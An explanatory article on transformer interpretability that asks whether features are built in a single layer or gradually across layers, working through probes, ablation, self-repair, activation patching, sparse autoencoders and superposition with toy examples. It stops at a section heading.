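# Do neural networks build a feature gradually across layers or in a single layer?

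## What does it mean for a layer to build a feature?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and the constants in the arithmetic, which training adjusts, are its weights. Language models have dozens of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and researchers can often read a property of the input from the activations in late layers but not from those in early ones. Suppose a model receives two numbers. A simple classifier trained on the activations at layer 20 may be able to tell whether the first number is greater than the second, while the same kind of classifier trained at layer 5 does no better than chance. The network worked out the comparison somewhere between those layers, but these two results don't show whether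 one layer did all of it or several each did a part.

### Layers that replace and layers that add

In a plain feed-forward network, a layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function $g$:

$$h_l = g(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron. The new list replaces the old one, so information in $h_{l-1}$ is lost unless the weights of layer $l$ preserve it.

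Convolutional networks, which process images, follow the same plan, using small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through an idealised circle detector. The first layer applies two detectors to three-by-three-pixel patches. A patch that matches a detector's pattern completely gives a response of 3, and one that shares only the centre pixel gives 1. The second layer combines the two resulting maps and responds most strongly when the edges lie where a circle would put them. The complete circle first appears in the second layer's output, after a first layer that outputs only edges. This is the textbook picture of deep learning, in which every layer moves the representation to "a higher, slightly more abstract level", in the words of a 2015 review that Beckmann quotes.

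Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work by addition. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (one list of numbers) for each token. The starting vector, $h_0$, comes from a lookup table. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

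The attention term moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. For the token at position $i$, a head assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$, takes the vectors at those positions, passes them through a matrix and adds the weighted sum to the stream at $i$. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward sublayer) works on one token at a time, after attention has made its addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

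$$\text{MLP}_l = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

Here $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, which depends on how well the stream matches the neuron's input weights, and $w_u$ is a vector fixed after training. The neuron can therefore change only how much of $w_u$ it adds to the stream. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each sublayer reads it, so the same write has less effect on later layers if the stream as a whole has grown.

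Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. One can therefore calculate exactly how much each layer contributed to some quantity. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing the opposite, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. They also point out that this additive structure is unusual. Even ResNets, the image networks that transformers most resemble in this respect, apply non-linear functions to the stream, so their activations do not break down into a sum of each layer's contributions.

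### A feature is a direction

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a word is plural, whether a line is a curve, or whether a number is the greater of two. Researchers usually suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Beckmann compares each direction to a slider, which layers move when they write to the stream. The slider's setting is the dot product of the activations and the direction (the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products). A probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from examples. In a toy case from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a network's three neurons have average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats, and the cat direction is the arrow from zero to that point.

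Beckmann's main example is the text "Michael Jordan plays", which a model should continue with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the stream starts with a "Jordan" slider at 1 and no information about the first name, which belongs to the previous token. Suppose that an attention head in layer 2 copies the "Michael" feature across. Both sliders are now at 1, but the stream does not yet have a feature for the person. In layer 3, an MLP neuron adds the two sliders, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 for the full name, but 0 for "Michael Jackson" or "River Jordan", where only one slider is at 1. When the result is 1, the neuron adds its fixed vector, which points along the "Michael Jordan" direction. Layer 3 therefore builds the whole feature, and the strength of that direction at this token is 0 after layers 1 and 2 and 1 from layer 3 onward. This sequence of strengths is the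 feature's layer profile.

The neuron's fixed vector can also point partly along "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". A later attention head copies this information to the token "plays", where the model makes its prediction. Beckmann argues that getting from the name to basketball differs in kind from detecting a circle, because the input contains no pieces of basketball to combine. The weights must have stored the association, and the name only triggers it. Beckmann calls this recall, as opposed to combination, but concedes that any single matrix multiplication can be read mathematically as either. Here, "building" a feature includes both, since each gives a value to a direction that was empty before the layer.

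### More features than dimensions

The example gives every feature its own direction and its own neuron, but real networks probably have too few of either to do this. A residual stream has between a few hundred and some tens of thousands of dimensions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When all five features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the network represented more than two by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

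Five features can be represented in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the two neighbouring arrows are 0.31, although those features are absent, and the readings along the two far arrows are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU removes all four false readings and leaves 0.69 for the active feature. When two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the same filtering reduces their readings to zero and leaves 0.31 for the arrow between them, so the network detects a feature that is absent and misses the two that are present. These errors are called interference. They do little harm as long as two features rarely occur together, which is why superposition is useful only when features are sparse. The overlap can also involve neurons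 in several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates overlapping features. Researchers record one layer's activations over a large amount of text and train a second network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary of directions. Each entry is a candidate feature. The method has had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten recounts that teams working on the same model got different dictionaries, and that an entry that looked like "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Another limit is that an SAE trained only on layer 20 can show that a feature is present there, but not where it came from.

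Some researchers now doubt that superposition is as common as the dictionary methods assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single meaning too loosely. In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert sublayers of a related model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models at the same rise in error and found that the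 largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

These results are compatible because a neuron may have one clear function and still be one of hundreds that contribute to the same feature. So even with a complete list of what each neuron does, we still wouldn't know whether the neurons that contribute to a feature are in one layer or ten.

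### Stating the question exactly

Let $d$ be the direction of a feature that a probe can read at layer 20 and not at layer 5. Since the stream is a sum,

$$d \cdot h_{20} = d \cdot h_5 + \sum_{l=6}^{20} \left( d \cdot \text{attention}_l + d \cdot \text{MLP}_l \right)$$

If the feature's strength is near 0 at layer 5 and 1 at layer 20, the thirty terms in the sum must add up to about 1. The layer profile could be a step, with one term near 1 and the rest near 0, or a slope, with each of the fifteen layers adding about 0.07. The question is which of these occurs in trained networks, for which features, and why.

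The equation assumes that $d$ means the same thing at layer 5 as at layer 20. If early layers used a different direction for the same feature than later layers, the equation could miss the early version even if it were well formed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested something close to this assumption by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This gives some support for drawing a layer profile, though there may be exceptions.

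Whether a feature is readable at a given layer also depends on the method used to read it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) tested two ways of reading a model's eventual next-token prediction from its intermediate layers. The first applied the model's own final readout directly to each layer, and in two models of 32 billion parameters it recovered almost nothing until near the last layer. The second applied a correction trained for that layer before the readout, and it ranked the eventual token first about 20 per cent of the time from layer 1 onwards. A researcher who used only the first method would have concluded that the prediction appears late and suddenly.

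A probe can also detect a feature before the network has built it. In the Michael Jordan example, the two name sliders add up to 2 only for the full name. A probe that adds them and applies a cut-off of 1.5 would therefore pick out the basketball player right after the attention head in layer 2 had copied the first name, because the probe would combine the two names itself before any neuron had done so.

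A jump in the profile also doesn't always mark the place where a feature was computed. When the attention head copies "Michael" to the next token, the "Michael" direction there goes from 0 to 1 in a single layer, but the feature already existed one position to the left. Even when a layer does compute a feature in one step, it may use intermediate results from many earlier layers, so the layers that write the final direction may be only some of the layers that contributed to it.

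A feature can also develop gradually over training, which is easy to confuse with being built gradually across layers. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later in training detected "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The network's weights were changing throughout that process, whereas a layer profile describes one input passing through a trained network with fixed weights. How quickly a feature emerges in training therefore doesn't determine how many layers build it. A feature could take weeks of training to emerge and still be built by a single layer each time the network runs.

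### What the answer changes for someone reading a network

If one layer builds a feature, a researcher can look at the input weights of that layer's neurons to see what activates the feature, and can test the explanation by ablation, which means removing those neurons' output and checking what the model can no longer do. If ten layers each write a tenth of the feature, removing any one layer's contribution leaves nine tenths in place, so an experimenter who ablates the layers one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Recalled facts seem closer to this second case. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something recognisably related to the fact.

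A feature can be half-built only if more than one layer writes it. If a single layer writes it, the feature's direction is empty before that layer and at full strength after it. If layers 8 to 17 each write an equal share, the feature is at half strength after layer 12. Later layers may already use it then, even though a probe with its threshold set for the finished feature would not detect it. If an engineer erased the direction after layer 12 to stop the model from using the feature, it would be back at half strength by layer 17, because layers 13 to 17 would still add to it.

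## In what ways can a feature take several layers, and how can they be told apart?

There are four cases to tell apart, two for each shape of layer profile. If the profile rises over several layers, each layer may compute the feature independently from the same inputs, or later layers may amplify what an early one has written. If the profile jumps in one layer, that layer may have computed the whole feature or only done the last step.

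In single-layer construction, one layer computes the feature from its inputs and writes it at full strength. In parallel splitting, several layers compute the same feature from the same inputs, and each writes a share of it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain why a transformer allows this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can be drawn as nearly parallel branches. Both receive everything that was in the stream before them, and the later one also receives the earlier one's output. If the later layer doesn't use that output, the two behave like one layer twice as wide.

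In amplification, one layer computes the feature weakly, and later layers read the feature itself and strengthen it. In sequential composition, earlier layers compute simpler features, and a later layer computes the final one from them. The final feature may then appear in a single layer, although the simpler features took many layers to compute. The Michael Jordan neuron was a short example, since it needed an earlier attention head to move information about the first name to the last name's position.

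### One feature built four ways

Suppose features A and B are each either 0 or 1, and a third feature, C = A AND B, must reach strength 1 after four layers when both are 1. The three features' directions are at right angles to one another.

Under parallel splitting, every layer has a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1), as the Michael Jordan neuron did, and writes a quarter of the result along C. Under amplification, only layer 1 does this. Layers 2, 3 and 4 ignore A and B and read C. Each adds 0.25 if C is already at 0.25 or more, and adds nothing if C is at 0. (Two neurons can do this together by computing ReLU(C) − ReLU(C − 0.25).)

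Both networks have the profile 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 when A and B are present. If either is missing, C stays at 0 throughout in both networks. Measuring C in ordinary runs therefore can't distinguish them, however many inputs one tries.

We can tell them apart by interfering with the run. If we ablate layer 1, the later layers still add the other three quarters under parallel splitting, so C ends at 0.75. Under amplification, the later layers have no C to strengthen, so it ends at 0. If we instead leave layer 1 alone and erase A and B from the stream after it, C stays at 0.25 under parallel splitting because the later layers have lost their inputs, but it still reaches 1 under amplification.

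In the same scheme, single-layer construction might, for example, have layer 4 compute C from an A and a B that were in the starting vector. In sequential composition, layer 1 might compute A and B from simpler features, and layer 4 might then compute C from them.

| Case | C after layers 1 to 4 | Final C after ablating layer 1 | Final C after erasing A and B behind layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer construction | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
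| Parallel splitting | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Amplification | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequential composition | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither intervention is enough by itself, but the pair of results is different in every row.

Real networks will be less tidy. A layer might read A, B and C at once, so the results would fall between those in the table. An amplifier might multiply instead of adding a fixed amount. If layer 1 writes 0.125 and each later layer doubles C, the profile is 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, and ablating layer 3 halves the final strength. The line between single-layer construction and sequential composition also depends on what counts as an input. Almost every feature in a deep network depends on something that an earlier layer did, so saying that one layer built a feature always means that it built the feature from particular inputs.

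### Reading the feature layer by layer

The easiest test is to train a probe on each layer's activations and plot its accuracy against layer number. The plot is useless for C, because a probe can combine A and B itself, as it could with Michael Jordan's two names, and so identify C perfectly from the starting vector. The same is true of A OR B. Both functions are linearly separable, which means a weighted sum and a cut-off are enough to compute them.

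Exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of A and B is present, is not linearly separable. A probe computes $w_A A + w_B B + b$ and answers yes if the result is positive. To be right about the two inputs with one feature present, it needs

$$w_A + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_B + b > 0$$

To be right about the inputs with neither or both, it needs

$$b < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_A + w_B + b < 0$$

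Adding the first two conditions gives $w_A + w_B + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_A + w_B + 2b < 0$. No probe can satisfy both. The best one gets three of the four inputs right, which is 75 per cent if all four are equally common. So if a probe for XOR scores 75 per cent at layer 5 and 100 per cent at layer 20, some layer in between must have computed a non-linear function of A and B.

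However, that work need not have been done to compute XOR. Since A XOR B equals A + B − 2C, a probe can compute XOR from A, B and C once a layer has written C. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found something similar in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. Marks gave the model statements about where cities are, some of them negated, and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. From layer 14, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the input either began with "Alice" or contained a negation, but not both. The model has no obvious use for that combination.

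Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and concluded that a deep stack of non-linear layers isn't enough to produce such XORs by chance. Marks leans, with some doubt, towards the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with "both are present", and that the probe adds these up. The result may not be universal. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, with the sentiment of product reviews in place of negation, reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, which a probe can achieve without any non-linear computation.

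Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of a feature's strength. In both the split and the amplified version of the AND example, C is at 0.25 after layer 1, and a probe can already compute XOR exactly as A + B − 8C. Accuracy therefore rises from 75 to 100 per cent in layer 1 and stays there, even though later layers add the remaining three quarters of C. In a real network, noise would make the rise more gradual, and the accuracy curve would depend on the noise as much as on C.

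One can avoid this by fixing a single direction, usually the one the probe learned at a late layer, and measuring strength along it at every layer. But the feature's direction may change across layers. Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder (a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once) on an 18-layer model and found that most features' directions drift substantially between layers, though much less than they would by chance. Suppose one layer writes a feature at full strength, and the feature's direction then rotates by 60 degrees over the next ten layers. Measured along the final direction, its strength starts at 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) and rises to 1, so the feature seems to build up over those ten layers even though one layer wrote it in full.

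The probe's training examples can also make a feature seem to build gradually when it doesn't. Marks points out that if feature B is absent from all of them, feature A and A XOR B always have the same value, so the probe learns a mixture of their two directions. If the network writes A in layer 5 and the XOR in layer 12, the strength along the mixed direction will rise in two steps. A researcher could easily conclude that A is only half built after layer 5, when it is already complete.

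### Dividing the final strength among the layers

Since the stream is a sum, each layer has a definite share of a feature's final strength. If $w_l$ is everything that layer $l$ writes, attention and MLP together, and $d$ is again the feature's direction, the layer's share is

$$s_l = \frac{d \cdot w_l}{\sum_k d \cdot w_k}$$

and the shares add up to 1. A layer may write a constant amount along $d$ whatever the input is. It's therefore better to take two inputs, one with the feature and one without, and to use the difference between the layer's writes. The effective number of contributing layers is

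$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_l s_l^2}$$

The measure is 1 if one layer writes the whole feature and 4 if four layers write a quarter each. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9, which suits a case where one layer writes most of the feature. As long as no share is negative, the result lies between 1 and the number of layers.

The same method works for the model's output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) divided the score of a language model's top-ranked next token into a contribution from each layer. The model also normalises the stream before computing this score, so the contributions add up only if the scaling factor is held at its value from the original run.

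The effective number of layers stops being meaningful when some layers write against the feature. If three layers write 1, −1 and 1, the final strength is 1, so the shares are also 1, −1 and 1, and the formula gives a third of a layer. If the positive and negative writes almost cancel, the final strength is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the shares very large. Taking absolute values and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 3 layers in the first example, which looks more sensible but counts a layer that removed the feature as one that helped to build it. It's safer to report the positive and negative writes separately.

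Negative writes seem to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers write at about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. The average cosine was about −0.2, so the part of a layer's write that opposed the previous layer's write was about a fifth of the write's total length. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way, and neither did neighbouring layers in the GPT-2 and Phi families. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on, so it isn't built into the architecture.

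Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input, because a cosine between whole writes doesn't show what happens to any one feature. They looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly, and found that the responses clustered around two values. A response near −1 means the layer removes all of what the previous layer added, and one near 0.5 means it amplifies the addition by half. For example, if layer 8 writes 1 and layer 9 adds 0.5, their shares are two thirds and one third, and the effective number of layers is 1.8.

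Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. The researchers didn't test this idea. If it is right, some features found at one layer will be gone at the next, and a profile can fall as well as rise.

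The shares don't show how the layers build a feature, even when every share is positive. In the AND example, each layer has a share of 0.25 under both parallel splitting and amplification, although under amplification the whole feature depends on layer 1. Under sequential composition, layer 1 has a share of 0 in C, even though C can't appear without that layer.

### Removing a layer, and the layers that compensate

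Ablation tests this kind of dependence directly. The experimenter replaces a layer's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on some other input (resample ablation), then lets the rest of the network run. Ablation worked perfectly in the AND example because the remaining layers followed the same rules as before. In real language models, however, the remaining layers' outputs often change in a way that makes up for the loss.

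McGrath and colleagues found that when one layer is ablated, later layers can partly make up for the loss, an effect now known as self-repair. They studied a model of 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They compared each layer's own contribution to the preferred token's score with the fall in that score when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the contribution. It should have been at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the loss. An earlier explanation was dropout,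 a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

A backup that restores 70 per cent of a feature is hard to tell apart from parallel splitting by ablating one layer. Suppose a single layer writes a feature at strength 1, and a later layer writes 0.7 of it if the first is missing. Ablating the first layer leaves 0.7, while ablating one of four layers that split the feature equally would leave 0.75. To distinguish the two cases, one has to measure every layer's write again after the ablation. Under parallel splitting, the surviving layers still write 0.25 each, whereas with a backup at least one of them writes more than it did in the intact network.

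Newer work questions whether backup components switch on when a signal is lost. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge true or false, each with a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on the partner statement, and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each step. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal had fallen past some level and would then contribute more. Of these 68, 52 were what the paper calls counterweights, which oppose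 the core neurons' signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

With a true backup, the shares in the intact network are right and ablation is misleading. The reverse holds for a counterweight. Suppose that a layer writes a feature at 1.5 and a counterweight in a later layer removes a third of it, leaving a final strength of 1. Ablating the earlier layer leaves 0, which correctly shows that the whole feature depended on it, but the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which give a misleading effective number of 0.4.

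The evidence for counterweights is good but narrow. It comes from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token, and the straight-line relation holds only while the core neurons stay within their normal range. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 Small circuit in which researchers first described backups. This circuit identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Of the ten attention heads that their intervention could affect, seven followed the same rule, all as counterweights, and the other three may work differently.

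The same paper shows that the standard kinds of ablation remove more signal on some inputs than on others. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so an activation of 2 would favour neither answer. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement itself does. If ablating a layer does more damage than its share of the signal would suggest, the ablation may have added a wrong signal as well as removing the right one.

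Ablating layers in pairs gives more information than ablating them one at a time. Under parallel splitting, removing layer 2 causes a drop of 0.25 whether or not layer 1 is in place. Under amplification, it causes a drop of 0.25 with layer 1 in place and no drop without it, since there is then no C to amplify. Removing a backup layer causes no drop while the main layer is in place, but a drop of 0.7 once the main layer has been removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this last pattern to search for backups, ranking components by how much their ablation effect grows after a primary set is removed. The method recovered the backup heads that researchers had documented in GPT-2 Small, and it also worked on eight models from other families.

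Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and found that performance often fell immediately after a skipped layer and recovered a few layers later. But in one of them, TabPFN 2.5, the damage from skipping an early layer usually lasted, as we would expect if later layers need something that only the early ones compute.

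### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of the original. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that represents only that the text is English, or that it concerns a location, has no effect, because both prompts share those properties.

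Activations can be copied in either direction. Noising copies an activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from the original run into the altered one, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

In the AND example, denoising distinguishes parallel splitting from amplification. We start with a run in which A is present and B is absent, so C stays at 0, and insert one layer's output along C from a run in which both are present. Under parallel splitting, the final strength of C is 0.25, whichever layer we choose. Under amplification, it is 1 if we insert the output of layer 1, 0.75 for layer 2, 0.5 for layer 3 and 0.25 for layer 4, because every layer after the insertion adds another 0.25. Backups are less of a problem here than in ablation,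 because denoising adds a signal instead of removing one.

Denoising has weaknesses too. If C needs both A and B and the altered prompt lacks both, restoring only one does nothing, so a researcher who tried them one at a time would miss both. Noising either one would destroy C. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings back C, but noising them one at a time reveals neither. Sequential composition usually has the first structure and redundant layers have the second, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise choosing between noising and denoising to suit the question.

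Denoising also overstates the role of the last component in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output fully restores the answer, because that output already includes the information the head copied. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that a single layer builds the feature, although the circuit builds it in two steps, in successive layers.

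Path patching, a more precise version, lets the replaced activation reach only one chosen destination. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, which corresponds to sequential composition, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the second, which corresponds to amplification (or a counterweight), the component affects the output directly, and the second component reads it and boosts or cancels the effect. In the AND example, we could remove only what the final readout receives directly from layer 1, while layers 2 to 4 still receive everything. C would then fall from 1 to 0.75 under amplification, but stay at 1 under sequential composition because layer 1 never wrote anything along C.

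### Checking that the direction is a real feature

All these tests need a direction to start from. If it comes from a probe, an untrained network is a useful control. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report a simple property of their input, the value of one of its entries. Before any training, a probe could already read this property from a late layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy, because the random weights had preserved the information.

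Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model explain each dictionary entry, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted which words would activate the entry. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones, probably because words are themselves sparse and meaningful, and random layers preserve much of that structure.

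In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random copies they mostly kept responding to one word or a few. An interpretable entry at layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that the network computed anything. The evidence is stronger if the entry responds to many different words that share a meaning, and if the random copy has nothing like it.

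SAEs also miss features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them frequent ones, although the dictionaries accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. So if an SAE finds a feature at layer 20 but not at layer 5, the feature may still have been present at layer 5.

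Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs on real language models while keeping their directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones, at 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Good scores therefore don't guarantee that an SAE's directions are accurate, and some of the apparent drift between two layers' dictionaries may come from the SAEs rather than the model.

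Methods that look for the largest patterns in the activations are also biased towards features that are easy to compute. In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to report two properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and the last step, reading the answer from the final hidden layer, was the same for both. To measure how strongly that layer represented each property, they calculated how much of the variance in its activations the property alone could predict. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives figures of over 50 per cent for the easy property and about 5 per cent for the hard one.

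This happens partly because the network learns the easy property first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first. It also happens partly because a hard property can be computed in several ways. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate features. A network that mixes such methods spreads the variance over more directions. The bias doesn't always hold, though. In one experiment with images, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

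Although the hard property took up only a small share of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about it, without affecting the easy property, by pushing the activations along its direction. Reversing the answer about the easy property took a larger push. A feature that takes up 5 per cent of the variance at layer 20 may therefore be complete, so a layer profile should compare a feature's strength with its own final value, not with the strength of other features.

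## Is one layer large enough to compute all the features the network needs?

A common argument for gradual building is that one layer is too small to compute every feature. A layer has a limited number of neurons, so it can compute only a limited number of new features at once, and a large language model needs more than that. Most features take only a few successive steps to compute, far fewer than the model has layers, so the model can compute them at many different depths and therefore spreads the work over its layers. But this could mean either that each layer builds different features or that several layers build each feature together.

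### How one neuron can serve many features

If every feature needed its own neuron, a layer with 10,000 neurons could compute at most 10,000 features. Superposition raises that limit. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a task they call universal AND, which is to compute the AND of every pair of input features, where each feature is 0 or 1. With 1,000 inputs there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The obvious design gives each pair of features A and B its own neuron, which computes ReLU(A + B − 1), so it needs 499,500 neurons.

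In their alternative, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is 0 unless at least two inputs in its subset are active. One neuron's output doesn't show which inputs were active, but many neurons read both A and B, and the average output of those neurons is a good estimate of A AND B.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons, a fiftieth of what it would need with one neuron per pair of inputs, and each neuron reads each input with probability 0.1. Any two inputs then have about 100 neurons in common. Let A, B and C be the only active inputs. Of the 100 neurons that read both A and B, about 90 don't read C and output 1, and about 10 also read C and output 2, so the average output is 1.1. For A and an inactive input D, each shared neuron outputs 1 for each of B and C that it reads, so the average is 0.2. For two inactive inputs,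 the average is about 0.03. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore correctly shows whether both inputs are active for nearly every pair.

This works only if few inputs are active at once. When $s$ inputs are active, the average reading for a pair with only one member active is $0.1(s-1)$. With six active inputs that is 0.5, the cut-off, and with eleven it is 1. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which there are too few neurons to compute every pair separately, but sparse inputs allow the same weights to serve unrelated calculations.

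Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs $m$. Their proof uses on the order of $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ neurons, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any reading. The result concerns very large $m$. For 1,000 inputs, $\log^8 m$ is about 5 million, ten times as many as one neuron per pair would require. The layer above uses only 10,000 neurons because it tolerates larger errors and may occasionally fail.

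When the inputs are themselves in superposition, a layer needs more neurons, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The errors can also grow from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that only reduce the interference in existing features. They show that a network about $m^{2/3}$ neurons wide can then carry out computations many steps long. If real networks do this, a layer profile could show a later layer reading and rewriting a feature that an earlier layer had already computed, much as in amplification. The evidence that they do is weak. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, as one would expect if later layers corrected them.

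### How many features fit in a layer

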